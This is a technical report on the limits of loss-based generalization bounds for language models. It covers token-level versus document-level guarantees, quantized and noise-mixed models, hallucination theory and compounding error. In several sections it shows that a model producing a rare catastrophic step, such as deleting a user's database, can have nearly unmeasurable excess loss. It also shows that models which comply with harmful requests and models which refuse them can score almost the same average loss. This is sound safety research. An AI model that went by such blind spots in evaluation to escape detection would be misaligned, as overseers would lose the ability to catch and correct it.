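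This theorem limits the excess loss itself on new documents, whereas a compression bound limits only the gap between the measured and the expected loss. But its constants are unknown, so it gives no figure for any actual model, and the rates can be very slow. With ten-dimensional vectors, a memory of ten tokens and $s_1 = 1$, ten times as many documents would reduce the second term by only about 4 per cent (author's own arithmetic). Kong and colleagues also concede that their model isn't suited to generating text. In real text most tokens are almost impossible at any given point, which their boundedness assumptions rule out.

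The dependent tokens within a document count as evidence only about that document's topic. The third term falls as $T$ grows because a longer text gives the transformer more examples of how the topic affects word choice. The rate at which the transformer learns the shared function $g$ depends only on the number of documents. Kong and colleagues leave open whether the tokens inside the documents could also speed up learning $g$.

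## Which text and which model does a token-level bound cover?

The theorem limits the left side of the martingale bound, which is the average of the expected losses $e_i$ over every position in the dataset. Each $e_i$ is what the model's average loss would be at position $i$ if the writer chose that word again with all the earlier text unchanged.

### New contexts

User prompts and the model's own earlier output are mostly contexts that the dataset doesn't contain, so this average doesn't cover them. Suppose the 2-bit LLaMA 2 model with 7 billion weights is given an extra rule that makes it predict nonsense whenever the context contains a certain string that occurs nowhere in the Amber dataset. No context in the data triggers the rule, so the left side of the inequality doesn't change. If the rule takes 1,000 bits to write down, the complexity term of 1.4 bits per token grows by about 0.00000005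 bits (author's own arithmetic). The inequality therefore holds for both models, with almost the same bound.

The document-level bounds of 2023 do cover new documents from the same source. Counting tokens instead gave up this coverage.

Strictly, the fixed contexts are those of whatever dataset one uses to measure the loss, though Lotfi and colleagues describe them as ones seen in training. Nobody outside Meta knows exactly which texts LLaMA 2 was trained on, but the bound on Amber is valid whether or not Amber was among them.

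In some applications, a fixed context is close to what people want. Lotfi and colleagues give the example of antibody design, where biologists start from a known sequence of amino acids and look for promising mutations. They trained small models on about 908,000 families of human antibody sequences. The best bound was 1.62 bits per token, against 4.86 for random guessing among the 29 tokens. Even here, the context for a second mutation includes the first, and that context may not be in the data.

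### Does the bound still require generalization?

Lotfi and colleagues reply that a model must generalize to achieve a non-vacuous bound even when the contexts are fixed, because the next token can vary so much. Suppose a long context occurs once in the corpus, followed by "fell", although "stopped" was equally likely. A model that has memorized the passage might give "fell" a probability of 0.99 and "stopped" 0.01. Its measured loss is 0.01 bits, but its expected loss if the next token is redrawn is 3.3 bits. A model that gives each word a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit in both cases (this report's arithmetic). Memorizing such choices throughout a corpus also enlarges the compressed file, which raises the complexity term.

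The argument works only where the next token is uncertain. In the middle of a licence text or a famous quotation, the redrawn token is nearly always the same as the original, and a model can perform well there by recall alone. To find out how common uncertainty is, Lotfi and colleagues computed the entropy of LLaMA 2 7B's predictions on contexts from Amber. Entropy was high for a large number of tokens, especially at the start of sentences. It tended to decrease later in a text, but the average at position 768 was as high as at position 128. These figures probably overstate the true entropy, since a model also spreads its probability when it fails to interpret a sentence, as in the example of the councilmen and the demonstrators.

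Their other evidence is a correlation between the left side of the bound and performance on other datasets. To approximate the left side, they drew 10,000 next tokens from LLaMA 2 7B, which stood in for the true distribution, and measured the loss of GPT-2 models on them. They compared this loss with the results OpenAI had reported for the same models on other datasets. The correlation was 97.9 per cent with average accuracy and 99.1 per cent with average perplexity, which is the exponential of the average log loss.

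I think these correlations are weak evidence. They come from four GPT-2 models, with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, all trained with the same recipe. Larger GPT-2 models are better at nearly everything, so any quantity that improves steadily with size will correlate with any other. The logarithm of the parameter count has a correlation of about 97 per cent in absolute value with both averages (my calculation from the published scores). A more informative test would compare models of the same size that had memorized their data to different degrees, since among those models, lower loss on old contexts might not come with lower loss on new ones.

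The downstream tasks also closely resemble next-token prediction, and none of them requires a long answer. In the accuracy tests, the model has to supply the last word of a passage or a word missing from a children's story.

The correlation is also with the left side of the inequality, which nobody can compute exactly, rather than with the bound. For the three smaller GPT-2 models, the bound gets worse with size while accuracy on the last-word test rises from 46 to 60 per cent, so choosing the model with the best guarantee would mean choosing the least accurate one.

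### Bounds for new text

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 bound the loss on new text instead. Yüksel and Flammarion (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity of Next-Token Prediction*, analysed models trained on sequences from a Markov chain whose next token depends on the last $k$ tokens. The error on the observed sequence falls at the best possible rate as the number of tokens grows. The error on new sequences has an additional term that depends on how fast the chain mixes. These errors do not have to grow exponentially with $k$, although they do for simple tables of counts. Yüksel and Flammarion also discuss whether the mixing term can be avoided.

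Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, give an explicit formula. Training uses $N$ independent sequences of $T$ tokens each, all from the same Markov process with a finite memory. The expected gap between the loss on a new sequence and the training loss is at most

$$\big(2B(1+2\rho) + \log V\big)\sqrt{\frac{\tau\, I(S;W)}{2NT}}.$$

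Here $B$ limits the size of the scores that the network turns into probabilities, $\rho$ is the context length, $V$ is the vocabulary size and $\tau$ grows with the mixing time. $I(S;W)$ is the mutual information between the data and the trained model, which can't exceed the size of the model's file. The proof compares two texts that differ in one token. Changing that token affects its own loss and the losses at up to $\rho$ later positions whose context includes it, which produces the factor $1+2\rho$. The martingale proof never changes a context, so it has no such factor.

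The formula is far from useful for a real language model. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA example, with 1.2 trillion tokens, a context of 1,024 tokens and $B = 10$, it bounds the gap at about 5,200 nats per token even if the data mix as fast as possible, whereas random guessing has a loss of 10.4. Kavian and colleagues also prove a version without the factor $1+2\rho$, but it uses the mixing time of the last $\rho$ tokens taken together, which is at least $\rho$ steps. That version gives about 120 nats (author's own arithmetic). They can replace the exact model with an approximate description that has nearly the same gap, but the description would have to be about 150 times shorter than the 2-bit file to bring the bound down to 10 nats.

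Their experiments support the idea that context length matters for new text. On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, longer contexts lowered both training and test loss over a substantial range. Training loss typically fell more, so the gap between the two widened.

All the sequences in this theorem follow the same transition probabilities, but real documents differ in topic. *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) assumes, as Kong and colleagues do, that a topic is drawn first and then a text on that topic. It uses the PAC-Bayes framework to bound the KL divergence per token, averaged over new texts on new topics. *On the Generalization Ability of Next-Token-Prediction Pretraining* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise.

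The theorem of Gong and colleagues comes closest to covering prompts, but it requires new topics and texts to come from the same distributions as the training data. Chatbot users don't sample their questions from a web corpus, and someone trying to provoke bad behaviour will deliberately look for unusual prompts. The theorem's training error also depends on the true token probabilities, so nobody can measure it on real text. These results still bound only an average loss per token on text from the data source, so they don't cover contexts that the model has written itself.

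### The model with the noise mixed in

The theorems also apply to a modified model, with rounded weights and a share of uniform guessing. The rounding is a minor problem, since people run quantized models to save memory. One could bound the original LLaMA 2 7B at 16 bits per weight, but the complexity term would rise from 1.4 to about 3.9 bits per token (author's arithmetic).

The mixing changes the model more. In the theorem of Finzi and colleagues, the share of uniform guessing is about $C/(1+C)$, where $C$ is the model's complexity per token. Their illustrative value of $C = 1/9$ gives a share of 0.1. If we generated text with the model that the theorem covers, which nobody intends to release, roughly one token in ten would be a random entry from the vocabulary. A 500-token answer would contain about 50 random tokens, and the chance of it containing none is about one in $10^{23}$. With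 the LLaMA example's $C$ of 0.008, it would still contain about four (author's own arithmetic).

A low expected loss for the mixed model doesn't guarantee a low one for the original model without the noise. Mixing can lower the loss by any amount on tokens that the original wrongly treats as nearly impossible. Suppose the original gives a token a probability of $10^{-12}$ and the token then occurs. The original's loss is 27.6 nats. With a noise share of 0.1, the mixed model gives the token a probability of at least 0.1/50,000, so its loss is at most about 13.1 nats (author's own arithmetic). A low loss for the original does guarantee a low loss for the mixed model, because mixing at this share raises the loss on any token by at most 0.11 nats.

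Bounds on the error of the first guess avoid this problem. That error is either 0 or 1 at each position, so it is already bounded, and Lotfi and colleagues can apply the same theorem to it without mixing. The resulting guarantee covers the quantized model as people would run it, though it uses a cruder measure of performance.

### Chat models and base models

Most people use a model that its developer has trained further for dialogue. Meta trained the LLaMA 2 chat models this way, using example conversations and human ratings of replies. Lotfi and colleagues computed bounds for both the base and chat versions of LLaMA 2 at 2 bits per weight.

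| Size of LLaMA 2 | Log loss bound, base (bits per token) | Log loss bound, chat | First-guess error bound, base | First-guess error bound, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4.28 | 4.54 | 47.6% | 49.1% |
| 13 billion | 4.52 | 4.77 | 47.9% | 49.8% |
| 70 billion | 6.14 | 6.40 | 56.2% | 58.3% |

(The paper's shorter table, which supplied the earlier figures of 6.39 bits and 58.3 per cent for the 70-billion model, appears to list the chat version in that row.)

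The chat version has a worse bound at every size, by about a quarter of a bit. But Meta's later training wasn't meant to improve prediction of texts like those in Amber, which are web pages, scientific papers and computer code. A chat model should answer a question even where a typical web page would continue with more questions, and changing its behavior in this way can raise its loss on web pages. We therefore can't tell from the bounds which version gives better answers.

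### When a wrong token is a mistake

The bound of 47.5 per cent on the first-guess error of LLaMA 2 7B limits how often the model's most probable token differs from the one in the data. Such a difference is not necessarily a mistake, because text can often continue in more than one acceptable way. If writers follow "rain" with "fell" and "stopped" equally often, even a perfect predictor will guess a different word from the writer's half the time.

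Little of the 47.5 per cent comes from looseness in the theorem. The complexity term adds about 6 percentage points and the term for measuring on a subsample adds about 1, which leaves a measured error of around 40 per cent (author's own arithmetic). Much of that error reflects ordinary variety in writing. The bound on how often the right token is missing from the model's ten most probable tokens is 22.5 per cent, and for the hundred most probable it is 12.6 per cent. If 47.5 per cent were the chance of a mistake at each step, and the steps were independent, a 20-token answer would be correct about once in 400,000 attempts (author's own arithmetic), which is far less often than people who use such models find.

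A prediction that matches the data isn't always correct. If a web page gives a false date for a battle, a model that predicts that date is counted as successful.

Lotfi and colleagues print a paragraph generated by the quantized GPT-2 model that has their best bound on web text. It reads like science news, with a study, a journal and a quoted lead author. But it lists Alzheimer's disease twice in one sentence and gives the author's affiliation as a "Duke Center for Bioethomics and Bioengineering", which seems to be invented. Most of the tokens are plausible after the ones before them, so a reader has to consider the whole passage to see what is wrong with it.

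Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the step from generalization on single tokens to generalization on full sequences is not yet fully understood, and that the quality of the text a model generates may matter more than its next-token loss.

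## How much does a low average loss say about one rare, harmful step?

Suppose we knew that a model's excess loss was exactly $\varepsilon$ nats per token, averaged over new texts from the data source. We could then put an upper limit on how often the model does something that never happens in the data, such as writing a command that deletes a user's database. For a long answer, however, this limit is only useful if $\varepsilon$ is thousands of times smaller than current estimates of excess loss.

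### From tokens to whole generations

Let $P$ be the distribution of texts of $H$ tokens in the data, and let $Q$ be the distribution of texts that the model generates. (Prompts, if there are any, come from the same source in both cases.) By the chain rule, the logarithm of $P(x)/Q(x)$ is a sum with one term per token. Averaging it over texts from $P$ gives the KL divergence between whole sequences:

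$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x_{<h}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x_{<h})\big)\Big] = H\varepsilon .$$

The contexts in this sum come from real text, but $Q(x)$ is the probability that the model generates $x$ on its own. A limit on the sequence KL therefore applies to rollouts without further assumptions.

Now let $A$ be a set of generations, for instance all those that contain a catastrophic step. Write $a$ for its probability in the data and $b$ for its probability under the model. If we average separately over the texts inside and outside $A$, we get

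$$H\varepsilon = a\log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b} + a\,\mathrm{KL}(P_A \,\|\, Q_A) + (1-a)\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{\bar A} \,\|\, Q_{\bar A}).$$

$P_A$ and $Q_A$ are the two distributions restricted to texts in $A$, and $P_{\bar A}$ and $Q_{\bar A}$ are the two distributions restricted to all other texts. The last two terms are never negative, so the first two, which compare only the rates $a$ and $b$, add up to at most $H\varepsilon$. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which sorting outcomes into categories can't increase the KL divergence between two distributions.

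If the data never contain the event, $a$ is zero and the inequality reduces to $-\log(1-b) \le H\varepsilon$, or

$$b \le 1 - e^{-H\varepsilon}.$$

The table applies it to 1,000-token generations (author's own arithmetic). The first row uses the excess loss of 0.25 nats that follows from the Chinchilla formula.

| Excess loss per token (nats) | $H\varepsilon$ | Highest possible probability of the event |
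|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 250 | 1, to more than 100 decimal places |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

At an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token, the bound is useless, and at 0.000001 nats it limits the event to about one generation in a thousand. When $H\varepsilon$ is small, the bound is almost equal to $H\varepsilon$, so limiting the event to one generation in a million would require an excess loss of a billionth of a nat per token.

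A useless bound isn't evidence that the model is dangerous. The bound allows for the worst case, in which the model's entire excess loss comes from the harmful event. In a real model, most of the excess loss probably comes from small errors in predicting wording. A model that gives synonyms slightly wrong probabilities at every position could have an $H\varepsilon$ of 10 and never do any harm.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, trained models on a graph reasoning task with three different sequence lengths. The sequence KL at the end of training grew in proportion to the length, but the models still succeeded at the task when they could make several attempts, including on the longer sequences.

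### Why a catastrophe can cost so little

The bound is also tight. Suppose a model copies the data distribution in 99 per cent of generations and produces a catastrophe in the other 1 per cent. It gives every text in the data 0.99 times its true probability, so its log loss on each text is higher by $-\log 0.99$, or 0.01005 nats. For a 1,000-token text, that is about 0.00001 nats per token (author's own arithmetic).

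We can build this model one token at a time. Suppose it matches the true distribution everywhere except at position 500, where it gives a probability of 0.01 to a token that begins a delete command and multiplies all the other probabilities by 0.99. All of its excess loss is then at position 500. If the model instead gave the same token a probability of about 0.00001 at each of the 1,000 positions, the total risk and the total excess loss would be the same.

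Giving a small probability to a catastrophe that never occurs in the data raises the log loss only slightly, because the loss depends only on the probability that a model gives to text that occurs. The catastrophe's probability affects the loss only by leaving less for everything else. Giving too little probability to text that does occur raises the loss much more, because the loss on a text goes to infinity as the model's probability for it goes to zero. The next table gives the smallest sequence KL compatible with each pair of rates (author's own arithmetic).

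| Rate of the event in the data | Rate under the model | Minimum cost (nats per generation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.010 |
| One in a million | 1% | 0.010 |
| 1% | One in a million | 0.082 |
| 1% | 0 | infinite |

Chen and colleagues give an example of the infinite case. If a rare event does not appear in a training sample, the model that fits the sample best gives it zero probability. The KL divergence from the true distribution is then infinite, even though the model is wrong about only one rare event.

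The reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$, would instead penalize the model for giving a text more probability than the data distribution does. It is infinite if the model sometimes produces text that has zero probability under the data distribution. But computing it requires the true probability of each text the model writes, which nobody knows.

Chen and colleagues propose a different measure, the coverage profile. For a number $N$, it is the share of texts from the data to which the model gives at most $1/N$ of their true probability. They prove that good coverage is what a model needs for Best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. In their graph task, the KL divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss wasn't always the best to sample from.

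Coverage measures only whether a model gives too little probability to texts from the data distribution. Suppose a model produces a catastrophe half the time and otherwise samples from that distribution. It gives every text half its true probability, so its coverage is perfect for any $N$ above 2. Its loss rises by only 0.69 nats per generation, or 0.0007 per token over about 1,000 tokens (author's arithmetic). Best-of-$N$ sampling can tolerate such a model if a grader rejects the bad answers before anyone acts on them, but an agent that executes its first answer has no such protection.

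### An excess too small to measure

Nobody can measure an excess of 0.00001 nats per token on real text, because the measured loss also includes the entropy, which is unknown. The Chinchilla formula gives its estimate of the entropy to only two decimal places, so rounding alone allows an error of 0.005 nats, 500 times the excess loss from the 1 per cent catastrophe (author's own arithmetic). The extrapolation behind the estimate surely has a larger error than that, and the published token-level bounds leave gaps of about a nat.

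More test data would not help, because without the true distribution we can measure only the total loss, not how much of it is extra. The 1 per cent model has almost exactly the same extra loss on every text, so we could spot it at once if we had the true distribution to compare it with. But a harmless model could have the same total loss on slightly less predictable text. Chen and colleagues note that the total loss, which we can estimate, is an upper bound on the KL divergence. At 2 nats per token and 1,000 tokens, however, this shows only that $H\varepsilon$ is at most 2,000.

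Chen and colleagues mention one exception. If the data come from another model whose probabilities are available, we can calculate the KL divergence directly. The event bound then compares a student model with its teacher, and we can use it to draw conclusions about harm only if we also know how often the teacher does harm.

Generating text is a much easier way to find this problem. If a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of occurring in each rollout, evaluators who can recognize it have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once in 300 independent rollouts (author's arithmetic).

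### When the data contain the event

If the event does occur in the data, a perfect predictor would produce it at the same rate, so a lower loss no longer pushes its probability towards zero. Suppose one text in a thousand contains the event and $H\varepsilon$ is 0.001. The inequality then allows the model to produce the event at any rate from about one in 6,300 to one in 320 (author's own arithmetic). As the excess loss falls, this range narrows around one in a thousand.

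Web text does include insecure code, dangerous instructions and false claims. Removing all examples of the event from the data would restore the case $a = 0$, but only for prompts from the same filtered source.

$H\varepsilon$ is also an average over all prompts, weighted by how often they occur, so the average KL divergence of the response can be as high as $H\varepsilon/\mu$ for a type of prompt with frequency $\mu$. If $H\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and the type makes up one prompt in 10,000, this limit is 10 nats, and the model could fail on nearly every such prompt (author's own arithmetic). There is no limit for prompts that never occur in the data.

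### Equal losses, different behaviour

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Position* with prompts that never occur in the training data. They trained small transformers on an artificial language of a's and b's with two rules: each text has as many a's as b's, and no "a" comes after a "b". A prompt such as "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it has zero probability in the data. A model can still complete it so that the numbers match, for instance by adding two b's.

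Ordinary training led to equal numbers on 43.7 per cent of such prompts. Reizinger and colleagues then trained other models with an extra loss term for completions of rule-breaking prompts, using completions with unequal numbers in one version and equal numbers in the other. The table gives their results.

| Training | Validation loss | Completions with matching numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
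| With misleading completions | 0.0223 | 0% |
| With correct completions | 0.0199 | 83% |

The losses are nearly the same, but the behaviour ranges from never following the rule to usually following it. Even ordinary training gave results from 34 to 63 per cent across 20 random seeds. Reizinger and colleagues call such behaviour non-identifiable because the loss doesn't determine it. They attribute the ordinary models' partial success to inductive biases, the tendencies of an architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others.

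They also prove a result about in-context learning (the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt), where the prompts are merely rare. They start from a distribution that has this ability and change it only after prompts that consist of $n$ worked examples and a question. They lower the probability of the best answer and raise that of the second best until the second best is slightly ahead, so the new model always prefers the wrong answer after these prompts. Its KL divergence from the original is at most about $\log 2 \cdot c^n$, where $c < 1$ bounds how often the separator between examples appears in ordinary text. With $c = 0.5$ and 20 examples, this is 0.0000007 nats for a whole text (author's own arithmetic).

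Reizinger and colleagues constructed the altered model by hand, so the proof doesn't imply that ordinary training would produce a model like it. Training favours some low-loss models over others, often in helpful ways, but a guarantee based on loss alone has to cover every low-loss model.

In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) study a transformer that copies strings of bits, always writing the bit to which it gives the highest probability. Suppose it copies some infinite string correctly at every length, giving each correct bit a probability of at least $1-\gamma$. They prove that for every sufficiently long length, there is then another string that it copies wrongly, even though its average log loss on that string is at most $-\log(1-\gamma)$ plus an arbitrarily small amount. If the model is certain about the first string, its average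 loss on the failed copies tends to zero as the length grows.

The proof uses a continuity property of transformers with common position encodings. If two long inputs differ in very few places, the model's predictions for them are almost the same. For example, a model that confidently copies a long string of zeros will make almost the same predictions when the last zero is changed to a 1, so it will still write a 0 at the end. The loss on that last bit may be large, but the average spreads it over the whole string. A loss of 10 nats on one bit adds 0.01 to the average over 1,000 bits and 0.0001 over 100,000 (author's own arithmetic).

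Veličković and colleagues tested this pair of strings on a small transformer and on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. As the strings grew longer, the two average losses converged, while the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply. The Gemma results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early.

Log loss can also favour the less accurate of two models on single predictions. Suppose that a model answers yes-or-no questions, always with confidence $c$, and is right a fraction $r$ of the time. Its average loss is

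$$-r\log c - (1-r)\log(1-c).$$

A model that is right 80 per cent of the time with a confidence of 0.75 has a loss of 0.51 nats. A model that is right 85 per cent of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a loss of 0.70 nats (author's own arithmetic). The second model makes fewer mistakes, but each one adds more to its loss. In experiments with a parity task, Veličković and colleagues found that selecting by log loss led to the wrong model mainly when the test data differed from the training data.

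### Tokens that depend on distant text

Research on long documents suggests that some real tasks also depend on a small share of tokens. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) begins with a test that asks a model to retrieve a number from a certain line of a long text. Most tokens in a typical answer repeat the wording of the question, so even a model that can't use the distant line predicts them well. Accuracy correlated strongly with the loss on the number's tokens, but hardly at all with the loss on the other tokens.

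To find such key tokens in ordinary text, Fang and colleagues computed each token's log probability twice, once with the full context and once with only a short stretch before it, such as 64 tokens. In a collection of government reports, the full context raised the log probability by more than 2 for fewer than 10 per cent of tokens. Models' scores on a set of long-document tasks had almost no correlation with their average loss over all tokens, but a correlation of $-0.96$ with their average loss over key tokens.

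*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that doubling the context improved the prediction of more than 40 per cent of tokens in almost all settings. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a gain of 2 in log probability makes a token about seven times as probable, while the 40 per cent includes gains of any size. For chains of reasoning that fit into a short context, the ordinary average worked better than the key-token average. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.82 for the ordinary average on one Gemma model, compared with 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of the key-token average.

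An average over a few tokens is also unstable. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) uses the key-token measure but leaves out texts with fewer than ten key tokens, because their estimates sometimes jumped to extremely large values. This problem would be worse for harmful steps, because most runs contain none and nobody has a list of the tokens that would start one.

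### Tokens where reasoning branches

Since 2025, researchers have looked for decisive tokens in models' own reasoning. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured the entropy of a model's prediction at each step as it solved problems. Most tokens had low entropy and completed a word or phrase. A minority had high entropy, and those with the highest typically connected one part of the reasoning to the next. The paper calls these forking tokens. To test their role, the researchers varied the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen, separately for forking tokens and all others on problems from a mathematics competition. They concluded that forking tokens need more randomness than the rest.

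However, high entropy is a poor sign that a token matters. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that a model may be unsure whether to write "company" or "company's", so entropy is high even though the choice doesn't affect the argument. Its method therefore uses entropy only to select candidate positions, then replaces the token at each one, lets the model continue, and checks whether the outcome changes. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that most tokens involved in planning a solution have high entropy, but fewer than 10 per cent of high-entropy tokens are involved in planning.

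A rare catastrophic step would probably not stand out by its entropy either. If a model chooses the delete command with probability 0.01 and otherwise always writes the same harmless token, the entropy at that step is only 0.056 nats (author's own arithmetic). A search for forking tokens would miss it because it would be one of the most predictable steps in the run. Substituting the token would reveal the danger only if the researcher had already thought to try that command at that position.

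### Where safety training changes a response

Researchers can see directly where in a response safety training changes a model's behaviour by calculating the KL divergence between the model's distributions before and after training at every position. The entropy of text is unknown, but this calculation doesn't require it because both distributions are available.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured this divergence for Llama and Gemma models, using 330 harmful instructions paired with harmful answers. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens of the answer, where a model begins either to refuse or to comply, than at later tokens.

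The decisive tokens are not always the first few, and their location depends partly on the training method. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a user's intent before deciding whether to answer. The divergence is spread over the assessment, peaks near the token where the model states its decision, and then fades. With *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, the divergence stays high throughout the response.

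In the same measurements, the divergence between the *SAVeR$^2$* model and its base model stays very low on a general dataset, which is why we can learn little about safety from ordinary text. Suppose that safety training produces a divergence of 5 nats at each of the first five tokens of a 500-token response to a harmful request, and none elsewhere. If such requests make up one text in 10,000, the average over all tokens is 0.000005 nats (author's own arithmetic). A model that refuses and a model that complies could therefore have almost the same average loss.

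### Why well-trained base models still make mistakes

The low-loss models with bad behaviour discussed so far have been hypothetical. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that for some kinds of fact, ordinary training leads to errors even on flawless data. The theory covers base models, before any further training.

They divide all plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors, and assume that the training data contain only valid ones. They then use the model as a classifier. It accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. The test consists half of texts from the data distribution and half of errors picked uniformly at random. If $m$ is the classifier's rate of mistakes, the probability that the model generates an error is at least

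$$2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

The miscalibration $\delta$ is the difference between the probabilities that the model and the data give to the set of accepted texts.

In the proof, every error that the classifier wrongly accepts has a probability above $1/|E|$ under the model, so many wrong acceptances mean that the model generates many errors. If the classifier instead wrongly rejects many valid texts, the data give the rejected set a large probability, and a calibrated model must do the same. But the valid texts in that set have a total probability of at most $|V|/|E|$ under the model, so the rest of the set's probability must fall on errors.

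Training on log loss tends to make $\delta$ small. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ is the rate at which the loss changes when you scale the probabilities of all accepted texts up or down together. If $\delta$ were not zero, a small rescaling would lower the loss, so a model that can make this adjustment should end up calibrated.

The clearest application is to facts without any pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. If a fact wasn't in the training data, no learner can tell the true date from the 364 false ones. Kalai and colleagues estimate how common these missing facts are with Alan Turing's method, which uses the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If this share is 20 per cent, a calibrated base model should give false birthdays at least about 20 per cent of the time. The exact theorem subtracts terms that matter in small datasets, so the guaranteed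 minimum error rate is about 8 per cent with a million examples and about 19 per cent with a billion (author's own arithmetic).

The event bound is consistent with this result. Suppose the model has to guess on one birthday question in five and spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. The excess loss averages 1.18 nats per answer, but only 0.0012 nats per token if each answer is part of a text of 1,000 otherwise perfectly predicted tokens (author's own arithmetic).

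Choosing the model with the lower log loss can mean choosing the one that makes more errors. Suppose two models have not learned a person's birthday, and the data always state the date. The first guesses evenly among 365 days, which gives a loss of 5.9 nats and a wrong date 99.7 per cent of the time. The second outputs "I don't know" with a probability of 0.99 and otherwise guesses in the same way. Its loss is higher, at 10.5 nats, but it gives a wrong date only 1 per cent of the time (author's own arithmetic).

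Kalai and colleagues therefore don't claim that errors are inevitable. A program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise says it doesn't know makes no errors, but it isn't calibrated to the text. Later training can also move a model away from calibration, as OpenAI's published measurements for GPT-4 show. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) studies the same trade-off in controlled experiments, because researchers can directly observe and change both the share of facts that appear once and the degree of miscalibration.

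Errors can also occur because a model is too simple for the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that sees only the last two words of a prompt. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He". The model sees only "out of" in both cases, so it makes the same prediction whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, and is wrong at least half the time. Real training data also contain falsehoods, which base models can reproduce.

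### How well loss predicts average performance

Log loss can still be a good measure of general ability. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared models from different developers, with different vocabularies and training data, and converted their losses to bits per character to make them comparable. Average scores on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics fell almost linearly as this loss rose. For each coding benchmark, the correlation was between $-0.9$ and $-1$. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) used this relationship to choose training data, and reported an average gain of 5.3 percentage points over random selection for models with about a billion parameters.

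*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) provides a stricter test because it chose its training methods by validation loss alone and ran no benchmarks until the end of the project. The methods with lower loss also did better on the benchmarks. The best combination of models beat the best model trained without the paper's regularization by more than 9 per cent on average.

The relationship is weaker for individual tasks and for some ways of scoring. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) found that each step in calculating a benchmark score from a model's log probabilities weakened the correlation with training compute.

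Loss and average benchmark scores both give little weight to rare failures. A catastrophe in one answer out of 10,000 can lower an average score by at most 0.01 percentage points, and a benchmark with 1,000 questions would miss it about nine times out of ten (author's own arithmetic). A strong correlation between loss and benchmark scores is good evidence that a model with a lower loss will answer more questions correctly, but little evidence about a failure too rare to affect either number.

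## Does error grow with length when a model continues its own output?

A language model generating text continues from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. Robots and game-playing programs trained on recorded demonstrations have the same problem, and much of the theory comes from research on them. In that theory, how length affects error depends mainly on whether the class of models used in training contains one that matches the true distribution exactly.

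### Next-token training as imitation

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The simplest method of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in every recorded state. For text, each action is a token and the expert is whatever process produced the corpus. Behaviour cloning with log loss is then the same as next-token training, as Rohatgi and colleagues note.

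The training data cover only states the expert visited. A driving program that steers slightly wrong may drift to the edge of the road, and its next action may be worse because the careful driver it learned from never went there. Similarly, a model that has written a false line in a proof must continue from text unlike the correct proofs in its training data.

### How a small error rate can become a large cost

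Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose that each of $H$ steps costs between 0 and 1, and that the learned policy disagrees with the expert at an average fraction $\eta$ of the steps in the expert's own trajectories. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as

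$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^\star) + H^2 \eta,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ the learned policy and $\pi^\star$ the expert's.

If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the first factor of $H$ comes from the chance of leaving the expert's path. The learned policy follows that path until the two first disagree, and the probability that they disagree within $H$ steps is at most $H\eta$. The second factor comes from what can happen afterward. The policy may be in states that the training data never covered, where it can incur the maximum penalty of 1 at each of up to $H$ steps.

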